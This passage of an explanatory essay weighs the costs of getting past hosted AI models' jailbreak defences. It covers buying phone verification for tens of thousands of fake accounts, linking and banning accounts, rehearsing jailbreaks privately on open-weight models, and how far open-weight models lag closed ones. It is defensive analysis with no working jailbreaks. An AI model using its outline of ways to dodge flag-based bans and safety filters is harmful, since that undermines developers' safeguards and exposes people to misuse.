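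An ordinary attacker would keep losing accounts. As an illustration, suppose the filter flags half the queries and the developer closes each account after ten flags. The number of accounts needed is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 660{,}000}{10} = 33{,}000$$

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives prices for one of the things a fake account needs. Many websites send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone, and dealers sell access to numbers that can receive the codes. The university's Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what they charge. At its average prices for the year to July 2025, the phone checks for 33,000 accounts would cost:

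| Country of the phone number | Price per check | Cost of 33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $2,640 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $3,300 |
| United States | $0.26 | $8,580 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $106,920 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $162,690 |

With US phone numbers, the accounts would cost 26 times as much as the attack, which cost roughly $330. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded criminal group. Bought numbers don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large dealer's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, a buyer who also paid for the numbers that failed would spend about $41,000.

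The Japanese and Australian prices are high because SIM cards are expensive and rules require photo ID. Identity checks could also raise the price of an AI account.

Opening 33,000 accounts is also hard to hide. Anthropic found roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Chinese developers used to copy Claude. UK AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. If a developer can link a few hundred of an attacker's accounts and close them together, most of them won't have used up their ten flags.

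### Testing in private

Spammers and malware authors could make most of their failed attempts in private, so defenders might see only the finished attack. SpamAssassin was free, so a spammer could run it on their own computer and rewrite a message until it passed. Antivirus companies have to put their scanners on customers' computers, so a malware author can become a customer and test malware the same way.

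A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so anyone testing a jailbreak on it has to send the jailbreak to the developer. Failed attempts can reveal the attacker and give the developer examples for training its filters. This gives the developer an advantage over defenders against spam and malware, provided it recognises at least some of the attempts.

Open-weight models remove much of this advantage. An attacker can download one, test jailbreaks on it as often as they like without losing an account, and try only the best ones on the hosted model. This works better for text jailbreaks than for optimised images, which transfer less reliably. The attacker still can't test jailbreaks in advance against a filter that the developer keeps secret.

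### What hosted defences still protect

Since people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, defences on hosted models mainly protect abilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

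Open-weight models are further behind in some of the skills that matter here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In August, the UK institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in October.

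If a hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model will probably have it between April and August. Defenders can benefit from the delay if they act during it, for instance by using the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in software. But models that are months behind can already do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack.

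These lags are averages over many tasks, so the lag for a particular kind of dangerous knowledge could be longer or shorter. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An attacker also needs hardware that can run the model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year, so an attacker without access to larger machines may have to wait longer.

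Prompt injection is different because an open-weight model doesn't contain the victim's emails. The model can help a thief prepare, but the thief still has to trick the agent that can read the emails.
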